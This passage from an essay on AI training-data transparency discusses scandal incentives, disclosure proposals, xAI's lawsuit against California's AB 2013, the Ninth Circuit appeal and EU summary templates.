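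The mistake lasted six months and appeared in a press release for a Senate bill. Pfefferkorn points out that Amazon could have prevented it with a few sentences about what it was scanning, how loosely it had set the scan, and what the reports did not contain. An undefined aggregate number can mislead as badly as a page of excerpts, and when the data is closed, nobody outside can correct the error.

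### A publisher that could not prove its case

Secrecy also hurts people who suspect that a developer has used their work. The publisher Like Company, which is suing Google in Hungary, runs a news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. When someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article, its summary included a pool 25 metres long and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

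The company could show the court that answer but had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles, which is partly why Szpunar set the training questions aside as hypothetical. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had already called the case "factually murky" in a comment urging the court to be cautious.

Secrecy was only part of the reason for this result. The right that Like Company invokes covers only online uses, and Szpunar does not count training as one, so a complete list of Google's data might not have saved this part of the claim. He adds that EU law generally allows training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Two more Hungarian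 cases about generative AI are waiting behind this one, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. But secrecy would still be an obstacle for a publisher with a better legal claim.

Amazon has used that obstacle in its defence against an American lawsuit. Three YouTube creators accuse the company of scraping millions of videos to train its video model, Nova Reel. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon asked a Seattle court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the creators had not linked the model to particular datasets and that their claims were therefore "entirely speculative". Meta had to defend what it did with the books in Books3 because it had named the dataset, whereas Amazon can argue that nobody has shown it did anything. Courts can order a company to open its data, but usually only after the claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

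### Why scandal rewards secrecy more than cleaning

Together, these cases and the arithmetic show that developers have a perverse incentive to keep their data closed. Suppose a scandal costs a developer 20 million dollars. If its data is public and contains 10,000 vile documents, someone will almost certainly find twenty, which is enough to cause a scandal. If the data is closed and the chance of a leak is 5 percent, the expected cost is 1 million dollars. Closing the data therefore saves the developer about 19 million dollars.

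If the open developer spends heavily on filters and removes nine in ten of its vile documents, it still has 1,000. That is more than enough for the same article, so the damage it can expect from a scandal barely falls. When people are outraged without considering how common such documents are, developers are punished for publishing their data and get almost no credit for cleaning it. The figures here are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten.

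In practice, open developers have suffered most of the consequences. LAION's main dataset was unavailable for eight months, and EleutherAI had to answer a lawsuit. Google used LAION data for its first Imagen model, as PetaPixel notes, but had no public dataset to withdraw. Fear of scandal is probably only one cause of the decline in openness that Longpre and colleagues measured, since copyright suits and competition also give developers reasons to disclose less.

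### Making exposure fairer

The easiest improvement is for journalists and researchers to publish rates along with examples. An invented report might read: "We searched all 10 billion documents for praise of mass murder. Our program flagged 12,000. We read 500 of those, and 410 were genuine. That implies about 9,800 in total, or one in a million. The same method finds 40 in a million in an unfiltered crawl. Here are five of the documents we found." A reader can see that the developer removed most of the material and can still be disgusted by the rest. Developers could prevent much of the outrage by publishing such figures themselves. Rates must come with definitions of what was counted, as the confusion over Amazon's reports showed, and a low rate should not excuse the presence of illegal images or somebody's medical file.

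Notice before publication would have helped with LAION-5B. People who find security flaws in software usually tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period. Google's team of bug hunters normally allows 90 days. For live links to abuse images, the period should be much shorter, perhaps a few days, and child protection groups should be told at once. A closed developer could use the notice period to quietly delete the evidence, so the deadline has to be firm and the finder should keep proof of what was there. It would also help if the developer had published a fingerprint of its data before training, as suggested earlier for inspections.

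People who report what they find also need protection. Researchers who search for abuse images risk breaking the law themselves, which is why LAION wants child protection groups to share their fingerprint lists more widely. An employee at a closed laboratory may risk her job. A developer that reports its own mistake may give evidence to someone who later sues it, and a legislature could reduce that risk by barring courts from using a prompt and complete report as proof of wrongdoing. The protection should cover only the report, so that a company can't escape liability for its conduct by filing one. It should also apply only if the report is usable. Amazon was not obliged to tell NCMEC where the images it reported came from, and after the Bloomberg story NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that a better form would achieve little while companies choose what to put in it.

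All of these would mostly limit the damage to developers who are already open. Equal duties for closed developers would change the incentive to keep training data secret. A law could require every large developer to scan its training data against the same lists of known abuse images. Each would publish how many files it scanned, how many matched, how many matches a trained reviewer confirmed and whether it removed the files before training. It would report the sources privately to the police or to a body such as NCMEC. This should be manageable, because Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they already scan. A small open project could use a shared service.

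Inspectors would need a way to notice if a closed developer scanned badly or reported falsely. They could secretly add fingerprints of a few hundred harmless pictures that are common on the web to the official list. A developer that scanned properly would report many of them, so inspectors would have reason to question one that reported none. The same approach could extend to lawful but troubling material, such as racial abuse or leaked medical records, though regulators would first have to agree on definitions and would probably have to accept sampled estimates.

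If such figures had existed for Google and OpenAI in December 2023, readers could have compared them with LAION's rate of one link in 5.8 million and found out whether the open dataset was worse than theirs.

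## How much secrecy the law protects

A law that made every large developer publish the results of such scans would probably be challenged in court. California's AB 2013 requires much less, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued the state over it on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case is one of the first to test how much a US state can make a developer disclose about its training data.

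### What developers stand to lose

xAI relies mainly on trade secrecy. In its request for an injunction, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it gives the example of legal data. Many developers take judgments from the courts' own websites. A developer that also thought of Justia, a free legal site, or that gathered lawyers' briefs might have a better legal model until its rivals learned where the text came from. xAI says the same of the size of its datasets and of its cleaning methods, because these show what its engineers found to work.

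The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The objection is fair morally but weaker legally, since courts have held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

A summary of a dataset need not reveal anything about any particular person, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold one, though it is a strong reason not to publish the dataset itself.

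Security concerns can support both secrecy and disclosure. Someone who knows which small sites a developer crawls could plant text on them, and a list of pages removed for describing weapons would help people find those pages. But CAIDP argues that removing some data is probably the best protection against misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it. AB 2013 would not help them much, since it requires developers to disclose only whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose.

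Developers also fear lawsuits. There is little reason for the law to help a company hide evidence of wrongdoing, but courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful. A developer could act in good faith, describe its data honestly and still face a lawsuit for enormous damages.

| Form of disclosure | Trade secrets | Privacy | Security | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset release | High risk | High risk | High risk if it includes dangerous text | High risk |
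| Datasheet | Some risk, if it names suppliers | Low risk | Low risk | Some risk, from answers on consent and licences |
| Aggregate summary | Low risk for ranges, higher for named sites | Very low risk | Low risk | Some risk, if it names sites or pirated collections |
| Reasoned explanation | Some risk, because it shows what worked | Low risk | Some risk, if it helps people evade a filter | Some risk, because it records what staff knew |
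| Confidential access | Low risk, unless an inspector leaks | Low risk, with good security | Low risk, with good security | High risk if the inspector works for a claimant |

### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying. Trade secrets can count as property. An owner claiming a trade secret must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it, and that the owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI says that its staff sign confidentiality agreements, that it limits access to each dataset by role and time, and that it stages mock break-ins.

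Its bolder claim is that AB 2013 takes this property outright, because an owner's most important right is to keep others out, and the owner of a secret loses that right once the secret is published. If the court rejects that claim, it would instead weigh three factors: how much money the owner loses, whether the owner could reasonably have expected the law to leave the property alone, and what kind of action the government took.

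Expectations mattered most in the leading case, which Monsanto brought over pesticide data it had given to the government. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the company could have a claim for data it submitted while the statute promised confidentiality, but not after Congress changed the statute. xAI began developing models in spring 2023, and California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the law also covers systems released since January 2022, which could strengthen xAI's claim. On this reasoning, xAI has a better case for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the governor signed the law, than for anything it has built since.

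The claim's main weakness is that xAI has not shown that the law requires it to reveal a secret. It has already posted a summary that it says reveals no secrets, and it fears only that California will demand more. Sokhansanj notes that if the state accepts summaries as general as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI would probably have to explain why complying would burden it more than its competitors.

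On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. To obtain a block, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but he found that xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Justia example is similarly general, describing what some developers might do rather than what xAI does. Courts can let a company describe its secrets under seal, so xAI could have been more specific without revealing them to rivals.

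### When a state can make a company speak

xAI also argues that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to talk about its data. The First Amendment can protect a company from having to state even plain facts. How good a reason the state needs depends on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What it demands of the law | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
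| Intermediate scrutiny | It must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| The relaxed *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on advertising | It must require only factual, uncontroversial information, with good reason and without undue burden | California and its supporters |

Strict scrutiny is very hard for a law to survive. If the appeals court adopted it broadly, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including state AI safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

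xAI argues that the law should face strict scrutiny because its exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others, and because California wants to expose biased data to influence what models say. Bernal rejected this. Excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give customers information about a product. He saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data.

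The two sides disagree most about who would use the summaries. xAI argues that consumers care how well a model performs and cannot judge that from the sources or size of its data, whereas competitors have the skill and motive to copy what they learn. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI adds in its appeal that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals. California replies that the information helps people compare systems and identify the causes of those systems' biases and limits. It calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

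The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about products, and does not think AB 2013 places an undue burden on xAI.

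Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares AB 2013's training data summaries to ingredient labels and lists possible users, including parents, artists and companies choosing software. The comparison helps California less than it seems to, because in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for Philip Morris against a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. But that law risked exposing each brand's recipe, while AB 2013 lets developers describe their data in general terms.

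xAI is probably right about most individual users, who showed little interest in training data in the survey by Smith and colleagues. But people who build AI products cared more about it when choosing a model, and they are customers too.

Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries, but he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on the speech claim because later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use. If California accepts vaguer summaries, they are less likely to reveal trade secrets, but the state will have more trouble showing that they inform anyone. OpenAI's five-paragraph summary, for example, helps the state answer the property claim but does little to help it answer the speech claim.

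xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague. A law must give people fair notice of what it requires, and AB 2013 defines neither "dataset" nor "high-level summary". xAI says this forces developers to disclose too much for fear of disclosing too little. Bernal answered that the list of twelve items makes the duty clear enough, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He left open whether data used in "development" covers more than data used in "training".

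### The appeal, and a ruling on climate reports

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Three judges heard the case on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. It is a difficult question for the state, because the twelve items in AB 2013 are only a minimum.

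The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The judges are deciding only whether to block it for now, so even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

Nine days before the hearing, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two other California disclosure laws, which cover greenhouse gases and climate risk. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The panel treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it found that the state probably could not make companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, which were "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations", or publish assessments of how climate change might affect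 their business. One judge dissented in part, and further appeals are likely.

If the judges in xAI's case follow this reasoning, most of AB 2013 seems fairly likely to survive. How much data a developer used, when it collected the data and whether it cleaned it are facts about its own operations. The items on who owns the data and whether copyright protects it are more open to challenge, because a developer that crawled billions of pages may have to estimate the answers. The panel objected to emissions reports that relied on estimates or on data held by others, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

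The ruling is a bigger problem for laws that would require reasoned explanations. Morrison Foerster reports that the panel objected to the climate risk assessments because they made companies predict an uncertain future and express value judgments on a contested subject. A duty to publish a filter's removal rates and test scores would probably count as factual, but a duty to defend a filter on political values might not. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish the measurements and give their reasons to a regulator confidentially, although a court might object to that too.

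Evidence that disclosure changes companies' behavior also helped the state. The panel credited studies in which requiring companies to report their own emissions led them to cut those emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Nobody has comparable evidence for training data summaries, so research on whether disclosure changes what developers do could affect which disclosure laws survive.

### Europe's compromise

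The EU decided in advance how to balance secrecy against disclosure by requiring detail in its template mainly where people need it to exercise their rights. EU trade secret law also allows rules that require disclosure in the public interest, so secrecy can limit how much a developer must disclose but does not remove the duty to disclose.

The template lets a developer hide whom it paid for data but not which large sites it scraped. A source like Justia would probably appear on the list of top domains, while a licensed collection of lawyers' briefs would appear only as a type of data. This seems reasonable, because people usually know about licences they have signed.

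xAI argues in California that the size of its datasets is a trade secret, yet its EU summary for Grok 4.5 gives the size range of the model's text data. So wide a range probably tells competitors nothing they had not guessed, and AB 2013 also accepts ranges. The domain list would be a much better test of how the compromise works, but developers have left it out of their summaries.

AB 2013 has no procedure for claiming that an answer is secret. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve that makes a property claim less likely to succeed. But a developer could black out every useful line, so a regulator would need to see the full version and be able to reject redactions it finds unjustified.

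### When silence is the cheaper choice

A developer may have no trade secrets worth protecting and still prefer to say nothing. Let F be the fine for silence and q the chance of having to pay it. Let L be what the developer would owe if it lost a copyright suit, and d the amount by which an honest disclosure raises the chance of losing one. Silence is cheaper when

q × F < d × L

In the earlier invented example, honesty had an expected cost of 5 million dollars. Under California's law, silence would be cheaper even if the state were certain to fine the developer. Under the EU's law, honesty would be cheaper if the developer had just a 1.7 percent chance of paying the maximum fine of 300 million. But if the developer could owe 2 billion for its training data instead of 100 million, that chance would have to reach 33 percent.

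Developers with the most to hide are the most tempted to withhold details about their training data. Bria AI, which uses licensed pictures, has little to fear from disclosing its sources. In principle, readers could therefore treat silence as a bad sign, but this doesn't work well when nearly every large laboratory gives vague answers.

Developers who describe their training data vaguely can still be sued, though the vagueness may make the claims against them harder to prove. xAI's summary for California names only broad groups of data, yet in November two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that Grok's makers had pirated their books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Once a suit is under way, a judge has the power to challenge an unlikely answer, which readers of a public summary lack. In another copyright case, Meta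 had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", as quoted in Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Legislatures could raise the fine or the chance of paying it. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, but more inspectors would not solve the problem if the fine stays so small. Alternatively, if a developer failed to publish a required list of sites, a court hearing a copyright suit could presume that it had copied the claimant's site unless it proved otherwise. Leaving a site off the list would then no longer improve the developer's chances of winning. To keep this fair to a small company that made an honest mistake, the developer could rebut the presumption by letting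 an independent expert search its data in confidence, so it would not have to publish a trade secret to defend itself.
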